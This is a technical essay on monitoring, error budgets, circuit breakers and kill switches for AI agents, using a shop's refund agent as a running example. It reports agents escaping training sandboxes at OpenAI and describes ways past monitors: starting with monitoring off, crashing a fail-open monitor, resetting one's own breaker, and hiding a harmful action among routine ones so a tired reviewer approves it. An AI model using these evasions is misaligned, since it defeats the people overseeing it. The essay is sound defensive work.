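Each trace witness writes an empty record every minute as a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence raises an alarm. But a heartbeat proves only that the witness is running. If somebody mutes the channel that carries the witness's alerts, the heartbeats will continue even though nobody receives the alerts.

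The shop can cover this case with a test alert. Every ten minutes, a separate service feeds the detector a harmless fake violation and waits for the alert to appear in the reviewers' queue. If the alert doesn't arrive, the service notifies someone through another channel. The refund agent must have no access to this service.

Neither method detects an agent that starts with monitoring off, because it never sends a first heartbeat and so nobody notices when heartbeats are missing. To find such an agent, the shop needs records from outside the monitoring. It can compare the number of model requests on the provider's bill with the number in its traces, or list every credential that has reached the payment system and look for any that don't belong to the gate.

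### What two published schemes measure

Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025) is a draft specification for AI agents. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the practice of running large online services by measured targets. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes a machine-readable file that lists what an agent may do, what it must escalate, what it must record and which targets it must meet. The paper includes example cards for a bank's payment agent and for an assistant that sorts patients by urgency.

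| Scheme | Indicator | Target | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Tasks completed | 99.5% | Agent |
| Microsoft | Tool calls that choose the correct tool | 99.9% | Agent |
| Microsoft | Response time, 95th percentile | 5 seconds | Agent |
| Microsoft | Average cost per task | $0.50 | Agent |
| Microsoft | Compliance with policy | 100% | Agent and gate |
| Microsoft | Length of a chain of delegation | At most 3 | Agent |
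| Microsoft | Hallucination rate, judged by a model | At most 5% | Agent |
| Microsoft | Gap between predicted confidence and actual success | At most 0.05 | Agent |
| Policy Cards, bank | Payment attempts that end in a policy violation | 1% | Agent and gate |
| Policy Cards, bank | Escalations handled within the agreed time | 95% | Reviewers |
| Policy Cards, clinic | Median time until a clinician has taken over and reviewed a case | 15 minutes | Reviewers |
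| Policy Cards, clinic | Escalations that clinicians later judge warranted | 0.9 | Escalation rules |

None of Microsoft's eight indicators measures gate coverage, alerts or reviewers. Even the compliance figure depends on the policy engine's decisions, so a call that never reached the engine may not lower the figure. The Policy Cards indicators are closer to what the shop needs, but they are targets in example files, not results from a working bank or clinic.

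A median can hide long waits. If 51 of 100 patients reach a clinician in ten minutes and the other 49 wait six hours, the clinic still meets its 15-minute median target. Measuring the share of cases handled within a time limit, as the bank does, would reveal those 49 long waits.

The clinic's precision target of 0.9 covers only the cases that the assistant escalates. An assistant that escalated one obvious heart attack and missed every other emergency would have a precision of 1.0. In a clinic, missing an emergency is worse than escalating a case unnecessarily, so the card also needs a target for missed emergencies.

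Microsoft requires components to fail closed, but its status rules can hide the fact that a monitor has stopped reporting. A period with no recorded events has a burn rate of zero, which indicates no problem. The overall status becomes "unknown" only if no indicator has any data. If the shop's gate stopped reporting while response times kept arriving, the status could stay "healthy."

The specification also includes experiments that inject faults, such as attempts to bypass policy or steal data. An experiment passes if the success rate stays at or above 90% of its normal level. This is a reasonable test of whether the agent keeps working under stress, but the agent could pass even if no alert fires, so these experiments can't replace the shop's drills.

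### Error budgets and burn rates

An error budget is the number of failures that an objective permits:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of events

With a 99.9% target, the budget is 1,000 misses per million calls. The shop makes a million calls in ten days, so its budget over 30 days is 3,000 misses, or about four an hour.

The burn rate shows how fast the shop is using that budget:

burn rate = actual miss rate / permitted miss rate

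At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. Suppose 60 of the 4,167 calls in one hour skip the gate. The miss rate is then 1.44%, which is 14.4 times the permitted 0.1%, so the burn rate is 14.4. Those 60 misses use 2% of the budget of 3,000, which would run out in 50 hours at that pace.

An alert that fires whenever the miss rate over a ten-minute window passes 0.1% works badly, as Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains. Ten minutes at that rate use only 0.02% of a monthly error budget, so a team could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its objective.

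Google then tries a 36-hour window, where the alert fires only once a problem has used 5% of the budget. If the gate failed completely, this alert would still fire in about two minutes, because two minutes is about 0.1% of 36 hours. But those misses would stay in the window for the next day and a half, so the alert would keep sounding long after the repair.

Two pairs of windows avoid most of this. Pydantic, which makes monitoring software, takes the burn rates of 14.4 and 6 from Google's workbook. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* adds a short window one-twelfth as long. The alert fires only while both windows are above the threshold, so it stops soon after the problem does. For all of the shop's calls, the figures are:

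| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Miss rate | Misses in the long window | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | 60 | 2% |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 150 | 5% |

A steady burn rate of 2 would trigger neither alert and would empty the budget in 15 days, so someone should also check the remaining budget every day.

This method suits large counts. The shop issues about 21,600 refunds in 30 days, so a 99.9% target allows only 21 misses. One miss among the 30 refunds in a normal hour gives a burn rate of 33, so the shop might as well investigate every miss.

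The burn-rate formula in Microsoft's specification needs correction before anyone uses it. The default thresholds, a burn rate of 2 for a warning and 10 for a critical alert, are sensible. But the formula divides the permitted error rate by the number of seconds in the 30-day period. In the specification's own example, five of 100 events fail against a target of 99.5%. The usual definition gives a burn rate of 5% / 0.5% = 10, while the specification's formula gives about 25.9 million. With that formula, one miss among the shop's 100,000 daily calls would produce a burn rate near 26,000 and set off the critical alert.

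The budget has a similar fault. The specification stores it as a fraction, such as 0.005, but adds 1 to the total for each bad event, so a single bad event exhausts the budget. The total also doesn't go down when old events leave the record.

### Violations that no dashboard counts

All these figures are based on detected failures. If the dashboard shows no violations this month, either there were none or the detectors missed them. The shop can estimate how many were missed by planting violations and checking randomly chosen runs.

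A seeded violation is a test case whose correct result the shop knows in advance. For the order-total rule, the shop could create a fake customer with a $200 order, have a test conversation request a $150 refund twice, and send any payment to an account the shop owns. The gate and the detectors must treat the order like any other. The shop leaves seeded cases out of its normal statistics. It plants some for every rule, because a detector that catches excessive refunds may still miss a refund to the wrong person.

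Suppose the detectors catch 16 of 20 seeded violations, or 80%, and flag eight real ones in the same month. The best estimate is that ten real violations happened and two went unnoticed. With only 20 seeded violations, the true detection rate could be from 58% to 92%, which would put the total between about 9 and 14. The estimate also assumes that real violations are as easy to detect as seeded ones. Real ones are probably harder to detect, since the shop can seed only the kinds it has thought of.

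Mavračić suggests a related stress test. A test system reads the same Policy Card as the live agent, receives synthetic inputs such as a burst of fraudulent transactions, and checks that each rule allows, denies or escalates correctly and leaves the required evidence. This can find a wrong rule but not a live tool that somebody forgot to connect to the gate, so some seeded cases should go through the production system.

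Random audits can find kinds of violation that nobody planted. The shop should draw the sample from the payment ledger, not from the traces. Reviewers check each refund against the order, the login record and the conversation. They can also check suspicious refunds outside the sample, but must exclude them when estimating the violation rate, or the estimate will be too high.

Finding nothing still leaves a possible rate. If a fraction p of runs contain a violation, the chance of seeing none in n randomly chosen runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 runs:

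(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 3,000 clean reviews, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. If the runs were refunds, that would still allow about 22 bad ones a month. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every violation. If they catch only 80% of planted errors, the limit rises to 0.125%.

At five minutes a review, 3,000 reviews take 250 hours. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 2,500 hours. Audits are practical for measuring common mistakes, but an organization of this size can't use them to show that a severe violation happens less than once in a million runs.

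### Whether severe violations may have a budget

Suppose a shop's agent reveals one customer's address to another. If the shop treated this like any other failure, a 99.9% success target would allow it to happen 1,000 times in a million calls, and the dashboard would still show the target as met. This is a good reason to set the error budget for such events at zero.

Both published schemes partly do this. The example bank card allows violations in 1% of payment attempts, but it also lists events that trigger an immediate review, such as a transfer made without an identity check or sent to a sanctioned party. Mavračić's validator rejects any card that doesn't list at least one such event. Microsoft sets a target of 100% policy compliance and puts every violation in its highest incident class, which pages someone immediately.

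The case against a target of zero is that nobody can meet it or verify that it has been met. Any agent with access to addresses has some chance of revealing one. Writing down an acceptable rate makes the shop ask whether the agent is worth that risk, a question it can avoid by setting the target at zero. A zero target also gives staff a reason to record a severe violation as a minor one, especially if recording it as severe would shut the agent down.

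A budget of zero can also break the software. Microsoft's specification treats such a budget as exhausted before the first event. When a team sets no budget, the specification derives one from "the strictest (lowest-target) indicator," although for success rates the strictest target is the highest.

The two positions mostly concern different decisions. An estimated rate of severe violations should inform the decision to run the agent and give it certain tools. Once the agent is running, a budget means that the first few failures need no particular response, which is wrong if one of them discloses an address. The shop can keep a short list of severe events, stop the agent and investigate after any one of them, and let lesser failures share the budget. The list has to stay short because if it includes a refund that is a dollar too high, the agent will be stopped most of the time.

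### How much a person can review

Several of these indicators depend on people who judge alerts and held refunds. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied scientists who test AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing, and can control it. Without these conditions, oversight becomes "nominal." An approval after two minutes doesn't show that the reviewer could have spotted a problem. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent.

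Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a problem. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately weighted toward hard cases, and had language models label them while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

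Whether a gate meets a precision target can depend on who labels its alerts. If a gate had escalated all 125 actions, its precision would have been 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and 64% by the cautious reviewer's. The shop should therefore have two people judge some alerts independently and publish how closely they agree next to the precision figure.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer's reliability r after ℓ reviews is

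r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before fatigue begins. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each one, down to 20% at the 65th. A scoring model rates each action's risk, and the gate escalates those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer.

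| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Beyond a certain point, more escalation made the simulated system less safe. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break or hands over to a colleague. The general direction is plausible, but the percentages are not evidence of how a real team would perform.

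The same model suggests that an attacker could hide a harmful action behind many harmless ones. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 routine actions was enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions. This comparison assumes that the less cautious gate still escalates the harmful action.

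Turan limits the argument to judgments with no objective answer, so it doesn't apply to checks such as the order-total rule.

The shop can test its reviewers by planting errors among the refunds they check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes missed planted errors as direct evidence of degraded judgment. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, since a decline may mean they have stopped looking. A decline could equally mean the agent has improved, and planted errors help tell the two apart. If the shop plants some early in a shift and some late, it can also see when reviewers begin to tire.

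### How targets get gamed

Once people's work depends on an indicator, they can often improve the number without improving the oversight. Suppose a detector produces 50 alerts, of which 20 are real. If an engineer raises the threshold until only 10 alerts remain, 9 of them real, precision rises from 40% to 90%. The dashboard shows that improvement but not the 11 real violations that the detector now misses.

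A second measure that gets worse under the easy trick makes this harder:

| Target | Easy way to meet it | Measure to pair with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate coverage | Count only the tools already connected to the gate | Refunds in the provider's ledger with no gate verdict |
| Detection delay | Leave out violations that customers reported | Share of violations first found outside the monitoring |
| Alert precision | Raise thresholds or delete noisy detectors | Share of seeded violations detected |
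| Review delay | Approve without reading | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Violation rate | Approve exceptions to the rule | Number of exceptions in force |
| Drill success | Announce the drill or repeat an easy one | Results of unannounced drills chosen by another team |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as those for volume of output. The shop's 15-minute limit could also discourage scrutiny if managers applied it to each reviewer. It is safer to apply the limit to the whole queue, so that the shop responds to a backlog by adding reviewers or holding fewer refunds.

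Developers can also game an indicator without meaning to. If they choose between versions of the agent by how many alerts each raises, they will tend to pick versions whose mistakes the detectors miss. Random audits can reveal this, so the shop should repeat them after each change of model or prompt. Seeded violations don't reveal it, because they test the detectors on planted mistakes and the new version may make different ones.

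Definitions can also change unnoticed. Microsoft's incident detector combines repeated signals of the same type from one source within ten minutes. If the shop switched from counting violations to counting incidents, a run of twenty bad refunds could be counted as one incident. Policy Cards have version numbers, and software can compare the versions. The shop could then see who changed the review limit from 15 minutes to 30, and recalculate the earlier months with the new limit before comparing them with later ones.

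## How automatic throttling works

When a check fails or an indicator passes its limit, software can restrict what an agent is allowed to do before anyone reads the alert. How much it should restrict the agent depends on the breach.

### From a slower pace to a full stop

| Response | What it limits | Breach at the shop that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the call rate | Harm per hour | Refunds run at 45 an hour instead of 30, and nobody has found a wrong one |
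| Remove write access | All changes; the agent can still look up orders and answer questions | Refunds in several conversations fail the ledger check |
| Simulate actions only | All changes; the agent still proposes them, and the harness logs what would have happened | A new prompt version leads to odd decisions that engineers want to study |
| Require approval | Changes that nobody has reviewed | The agent grants refunds for doubtful reasons that no coded rule covers |
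| Pause the session | One conversation | The agent keeps retrying a blocked refund, or tries to refund the fake customer |
| Stop all agents of the kind | Every agent with the same model, prompt or credentials | An agent discloses a customer's address or tampers with its own monitoring |

The order from mild to severe is only rough. Requiring approval blocks fewer refunds than removing write access, which blocks them all, but it also takes up reviewers' time.

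The shop should choose the response that limits the harm, even if that means skipping milder ones. Removing write access won't stop an agent from giving one customer's address to another, because the agent only has to read a record and send a message. Pausing one conversation is not enough if a new prompt caused the problem, because every other conversation uses it too.

Simulation works badly while a customer is waiting. If the simulated refund tool returns "success," the agent will tell the customer that the money is on its way when no refund has been issued. Simulation suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as an overnight batch of claims.

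### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker automates both the throttling and the return to normal. The names of its states come from electricity: calls can flow when the breaker is closed and can't when it is open. Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for the company's agent-monitoring software, uses these values:

| State | What happens to calls | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
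| Closed | They run, and the breaker counts failures | Three failures open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker refuses them and reports how long to wait | After 30 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | One test call runs | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again |

In an example with several agents, each agent has its own breaker, which opens after five failures and stays open for 60 seconds. An engineer can also reset a breaker by hand, such as after deploying a fix.

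A 30-second wait makes sense when a service is overloaded, because the service may recover if callers stop sending requests, but waiting won't fix a faulty prompt.

The breaker also has to count failures that raise no error. The tutorial's code records a failure only when the agent's program raises an error. A duplicated refund raises no error, and the agent usually reports the task as completed, so this breaker would stay closed. The shop's harness should record a failure whenever a ledger check fails.

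The tutorial throttles an agent at 85% of its daily budget and kills it at 95%, so an agent with a $50 budget slows down at $42.50 and stops at $47.50. These limits cover only what the agent costs to run, so the refund agent could send out $12,000 in an hour without coming near them.

In the tutorial's full example, an agent that reaches the kill limit also adds one failure to its breaker's count. The example's breaker opens at five failures, so this opens it only if it has already counted four others. According to a comment in the code, the added failure trips the breaker, with no mention of that condition.

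### Why the limit for restoring freedom should be stricter

Suppose the shop slows the agent when it proposes more than 45 refunds in an hour, and lifts the restriction as soon as the count is back at 45. On a day when the count stays between 43 and 47, the restriction would keep switching on and off. A stricter condition for lifting it, such as three hours in a row below 35, prevents this. Engineers call such a gap between two limits hysteresis. Modgil's trigger for stuck coding agents also used hysteresis, firing at 0.7 and resetting only below 0.5.

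Throttling also makes it harder to tell whether the agent has improved. Once the throttle stops the agent from issuing refunds, the number of wrong refunds falls to zero, even if nobody has fixed the fault. The shop therefore has to examine the refunds the agent proposes, including those the throttle held back.

One successful test call is weak evidence too. If a fault spoils one refund in five, a single test succeeds 80% of the time, and the breaker then closes with the fault still there. As with random audits, rarer faults take more tests to rule out. It takes 14 tests to bring the chance of missing this fault below 5%, and 59 for a fault that spoils one refund in 20. The tests must also recreate the conditions of the fault. If refunds go wrong only after a timeout, successful tests without a timeout are no evidence that the fault has been fixed.

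### CASE: autonomy that shrinks with the error budget

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a more gradual throttle. CASE is a scheme for governing agents in large companies, and one of its rules makes an agent's autonomy depend on how much of its error budget remains:

a(t) = g(B_remaining(t))

Here a(t) is the agent's autonomy at time t, and g is a function that never decreases as the remaining budget grows. Ordinary failures, invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns use up the budget. As the budget shrinks, more of the agent's decisions go to people. When it reaches zero, the agent cannot gain more autonomy.

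CASE leaves the choice of g open. If the shop tolerated errors in 0.5% of its 21,600 monthly refunds, the budget would be 108 wrong refunds, and g could look like this:

| Wrong refunds so far | Budget left | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 54 | At least 50% | Issue refunds up to $200 |
| 55 to 81 | 25% to 49% | Issue refunds up to $50; larger ones need approval |
| 82 to 107 | Under 25% | Propose refunds, all of which need approval |
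| 108 or more | None | Look up orders |

A weakness of the formula is that autonomy depends only on the remaining budget. An agent with 50% left has the same freedom whether its budget is shrinking or recovering, so the rule can't make freedom harder to restore than to remove. With a rolling 30-day budget, old errors eventually drop out of the count, and the agent would regain its freedom even if nobody had fixed anything. The rule is also slow to restrict the agent. It could issue 54 wrong refunds in one afternoon before this version of g imposed any restriction, so the shop would still need a circuit breaker.

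In three studies, Telukunta and colleagues sorted documented agent failures by type, compared the features of 22 tools, and rated 35 public deployments for maturity. They write that they have run the mechanisms behind CASE's principles in production, but none of the studies tested whether the rule prevents failures by reducing an agent's autonomy.

### Tiers and budgets on Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design that sets an agent's autonomy by the kind of action and where it takes place. The design is for agents that manage Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many servers. In the table, "staging" means a rehearsal copy of the production system.

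| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

By this standard, the refund agent already has too much freedom, because it changes a production system without approval. To follow the table, the shop would have to review 30 refunds an hour. At five minutes each, that would keep two or three people busy at all hours.

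Each agent and each session also has budgets for tool calls, changes within a time window, model tokens and money. A circuit breaker opens when an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, repeatedly makes calls that break policy, or makes a change that doesn't help with the problem that prompted it. The incident then goes to a person.

The last of these triggers catches a failure that an error count would miss. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an agent keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database the program depends on. Each restart succeeds, so a breaker that counts errors would stay closed.

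The architecture also has a kill switch that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its processes and cuts off its network access. Revoking the identity should stop the agent by itself, because every action has to pass through a gateway that checks the agent's identity.

Nobody has tested this design either. Podala Narasimha matches threats to controls and discusses four attacks, but reports no measurements and leaves experiments to future work.

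### Stopping in the middle of a transaction

Stopping an agent at the wrong time can cause harm. Suppose the shop gives its agent a third tool that cancels orders, and the agent cancels an order before refunding it. If the throttle removes write access between the two steps, the customer loses the order and doesn't get the refund.

The harness can avoid this by keeping a list of open transactions. When the throttle comes on, the harness starts no new transactions. For each open one, it either completes the remaining steps or runs operations that offset the steps already done. The harness should do this itself because the agent's behavior set off the throttle. It also needs its own account, because otherwise a kill switch that revokes the agent's identity would stop the cleanup as well.

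Some breaches still call for an immediate stop. If the agent is sending money to a thief, letting it finish the transaction would complete the theft, which is worse than leaving orders half-finished. An immediate stop can't recall a refund that has already reached the payment provider, so the harness has to mark the refund as pending and keep checking the ledger until it settles.

### Agents that a stop doesn't reach

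An agent that delegates work may leave other agents running when it stops. In Podala Narasimha's design, each agent has its own identity, so revoking one agent's identity doesn't stop the agents it gave tasks to. If the trace records the parent of every run, the harness can follow those links and stop all of an agent's descendants. It should block new delegation first, or new agents may start while it is stopping the existing ones.

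CASE includes switches that stop a whole fleet of agents or a smaller group, and quarterly drills that record how long a stop takes. A group switch lets the shop stop its refund agents without stopping the ones that answer questions about delivery.

An organization can't always stop other organizations' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, find that an organization can reach every agent in a system only if it governs all of them. When several organizations share an environment, none of them can reach every agent, even if they have agreed on rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. If a supplier's agent floods the shop with requests, the shop can refuse them and revoke any access it granted, but only the supplier can stop the agent.

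### An automatic stop that failed

On September 20, 2026, an automatic stop failed to act at OpenAI. This happened in training, not in production. An agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives these times from OpenAI's incident report:

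| Time since the first successful query | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | An alert fires |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges the alert |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff stop the training run by hand |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also reports an alert within 15 minutes, with human review starting three minutes later.

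According to Stan, OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the automatic shutdown failed. Neither account gives the cause.

Detection took minutes, and almost all of the delay came after a person had seen the alert. Under OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, staff would have paused the run about two hours sooner. The shop can guard against a similar failure by having separate software check that the agent's calls have ended after a stop, and page someone if they haven't.

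OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system called Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Before a model produces an answer, the software that runs it must get permission from Control Room, which refuses if someone has stopped the job. A second model that monitors the training can also stop the job. A stopped job can't get new permissions, so it ends even if it never receives a stop command.

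The model stops generating within 35 seconds of the decision. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. At the shop's usual pace, the refund agent would make about 40 tool calls in 35 seconds but would probably issue no refunds.

### When the monitor is down

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down or someone disables it, OpenAI's software blocks all model requests until Control Room works again. When The Insider reported this, the block applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes rules also fail closed, so the system rejects an agent's change if it can't evaluate a rule.

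If the monitor fails closed, the service stops whenever the monitor does, so anyone who can crash the monitor can stop the service. If it fails open, the service keeps running, but an agent can remove its own limits by crashing the monitor. For refunds, the shop should fail closed, because a late refund usually does less harm than a wrong one. It could let logged-in customers look up their own orders for a few minutes without the monitor, as long as the harness records those lookups for a later check.

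Software can also fail open by accident. The sample success indicator in Microsoft's tutorial records a perfect score when it has no data, so any throttle tied to it would stay off. The zero burn rate in the company's draft specification is similar.

Failing closed doesn't help if the monitor is running but misses what the agent is doing. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

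### Who may restore access

The agent must not be able to remove its own throttle. In Microsoft's tutorial, one line of code resets a breaker, so an agent that can run code inside the same program could reset its own breaker. The shop should keep the breaker with the gate, where the agent's tools can't reach it.

The shop can lift mild restrictions automatically once the stricter limit holds. After a full stop, two people should agree to the restart, and at least one should have no stake in how many refunds the agent handles. At OpenAI, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

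OpenAI also set a stricter standard for restarting training after the September incident than for stopping it. The company said training would stay paused until it had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weak points.

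In those tests, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Fixing only the original gap would have left those flaws in place when training restarted. OpenAI did not resume training the model from the incident, and TechSpot reports that it planned a new run instead.

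During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI says it has not yet reached that goal.

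The harness may also need to clean up the agent's context before restoring access. Telukunta and colleagues warn that refusals and failed attempts left in the context can cause a storm of retries, so they recommend trimming or resetting them.

### The refund agent's breach, minute by minute

Suppose the payment provider slows down before the shop has added its rule against duplicate refunds. The harness checks the ledger three minutes after the first attempt at each refund, and the breaker opens if three checks fail within an hour. The shop has turned off the automatic test that would otherwise run after 30 seconds.

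| Time | What happens | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Refunds start to take 90 seconds to go through, but the harness waits only 30 seconds for a reply | Closed |
| 14:02 | The agent refunds $40, gets a timeout, finds nothing in the ledger and sends the refund again | Closed |
| 14:05 | The ledger shows $80; the harness freezes refunds on that order and raises an alert | Closed, 1 failure |
| 14:09 | A second order fails the check | Closed, 2 failures |
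| 14:11 | A third order fails; the harness blocks refunds in every conversation, sends new requests to a staff queue and pages an engineer | Open |
| 14:13 | A fourth order fails, because the agent had resent its refund just before the breaker opened | Open |
| 14:14 | The engineer acknowledges the page and confirms that no refund call has gone out since 14:11 | Open |
| 14:30 | The traces show a timeout before every duplicate; the engineer writes a rule that blocks a repeat while the first refund's outcome is unknown, and tests it on old traces | Open |
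| 14:50 | A second person agrees to live tests; 14 refunds to the shop's own accounts, all with forced timeouts, produce one ledger entry each | Half-open |
| 15:05 | The agent may issue refunds up to $50 again; larger ones need approval | Closed |
| 15:05 the next day | After 24 hours without a failed check, the $200 limit returns | Closed |

The breach costs the shop four duplicate refunds, and about 27 requests go to staff while the breaker is open or half-open. If the breaker had failed and nobody had stopped the agent until two and a half hours after the first alert, as at OpenAI, the agent would have handled about 75 more refunds, many of them probably duplicated.

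With Microsoft's settings, the test call would have been a real customer's refund at about 14:11:30. Agents don't resend after every timeout, so that refund might well have gone through only once. The breaker would then have closed, and would have reopened only after three more failures.

A threshold of one failure would have opened the breaker at 14:05 and prevented three of the four duplicates. But it would also stop all refunds whenever a single check failed for a harmless reason, such as two legitimate refunds on the same order a minute apart.

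## When throttling without waiting for a human is justified

In the shop's breach, the breaker stopped all refunds at 14:11, and the engineer acknowledged the page at 14:14. For those three minutes the agent was out of service and no person had agreed to it. The case for allowing this rests on three premises:

1. Harm can arrive before a person can decide what to do.
2. People can usually reverse a throttle, but they may be unable to reverse the harm.
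3. A rule that people fix in advance resists pressure to carry on better than a decision they make during the incident.

If all three are true of an agent, waiting for a person risks a permanent loss to avoid a temporary one. Any of them can be false, so the shop has to check them for each agent and each kind of breach.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offers some support for fixing the rule in advance. In late June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious network activity during a security evaluation, but nobody stopped the evaluation. About two weeks later, agents broke into another company's systems. Raftari attributes such failures partly to divided ownership, since several teams each had some of the information and no threshold required anyone to act. The case shows the harm that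 can follow when the decision to stop is left open, though it doesn't show that pressure to finish caused the delay. Raftari hypothesizes that setting stop thresholds in advance will shorten the time from detection to containment, and leaves this for future experiments to test.

### The latency test

Raftari also gives a test for the first premise. A person can't prevent the harm if

shortest time to harm < alert time + stop time

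When a person has to approve the stop, the stop time includes the time they take to decide. The example below applies the test to three harms at the shop, using invented figures. All times are measured from the first sign that software could detect.

| Harm | Shortest time to harm | Alert and automatic stop | Alert and stop by a person | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends one customer's address to another | 1 second | 10 seconds | 20 minutes | Only a gate |
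| A payment fault causes more duplicate refunds | 2 minutes | 10 seconds | 20 minutes | An automatic throttle |
| Doubtful refunds add up to $1,000 | 100 minutes | 10 seconds | 20 minutes | A person |

The test uses the shortest time because an average would hide the fast cases. If duplicates usually took an hour to recur but once took two minutes, a person who needs 20 minutes to respond could be too late. Raftari also wants the times measured under a realistic workload, with many runs at once, since a reviewer who answers one alert in five minutes may need an hour to get to the tenth.

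### A rule for deciding

The latency test shows only that a person would arrive late. A throttle may still cost more than it saves, because most alerts may be false. A simple rule compares the two costs. Throttle at once if

p × L × D > c × D + F

- p is the chance that the breach is real
- L is the loss per minute if it is real
- D is the number of minutes until a person decides
- c is the value of the work forgone per minute
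- F is the one-off cost of the interruption

The left side is the expected loss from letting the agent run until somebody decides, and the right side is the loss from throttling it for the same time.

Suppose an agent handles larger sums than the refund agent, and its tripwire is right 0.9% of the time, like the shop's detector before any grouping or second check. A person decides after 20 minutes, the agent's work is worth $10 a minute, and each interruption costs $50.

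| Loss per minute if the breach is real | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of throttling | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.009 × 2,000 × 20 = $360 | 10 × 20 + 50 = $250 | Throttle |
| $1,000 | 0.009 × 1,000 × 20 = $180 | 10 × 20 + 50 = $250 | Only alert |

The two sides are equal at a loss of about $1,390 a minute. Dividing both sides by D shows how the speed of review matters:

p × L > c + F / D

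At $2,000 a minute, the rule justifies throttling only if the person would take more than 6.25 minutes. At $1,000 a minute, it doesn't justify throttling however long the person takes, because the expected loss of $9 a minute is less than the $10 a minute of forgone work. The shop should estimate D from drills and past incidents, since a review target can be far too optimistic. In OpenAI's September incident, D was about two and a half hours.

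The refund agent's caps make L easy to estimate. With at most 60 refunds an hour of at most $200 each, it can't lose more than $200 a minute. With the same costs as above, a throttle pays off only if the alert has at least a 6.25% chance of being real. An alert from the unimproved tripwire is well below that threshold, but one that has passed grouping and a second check is well above it, with a 45% chance of being real.

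### What the rule leaves out

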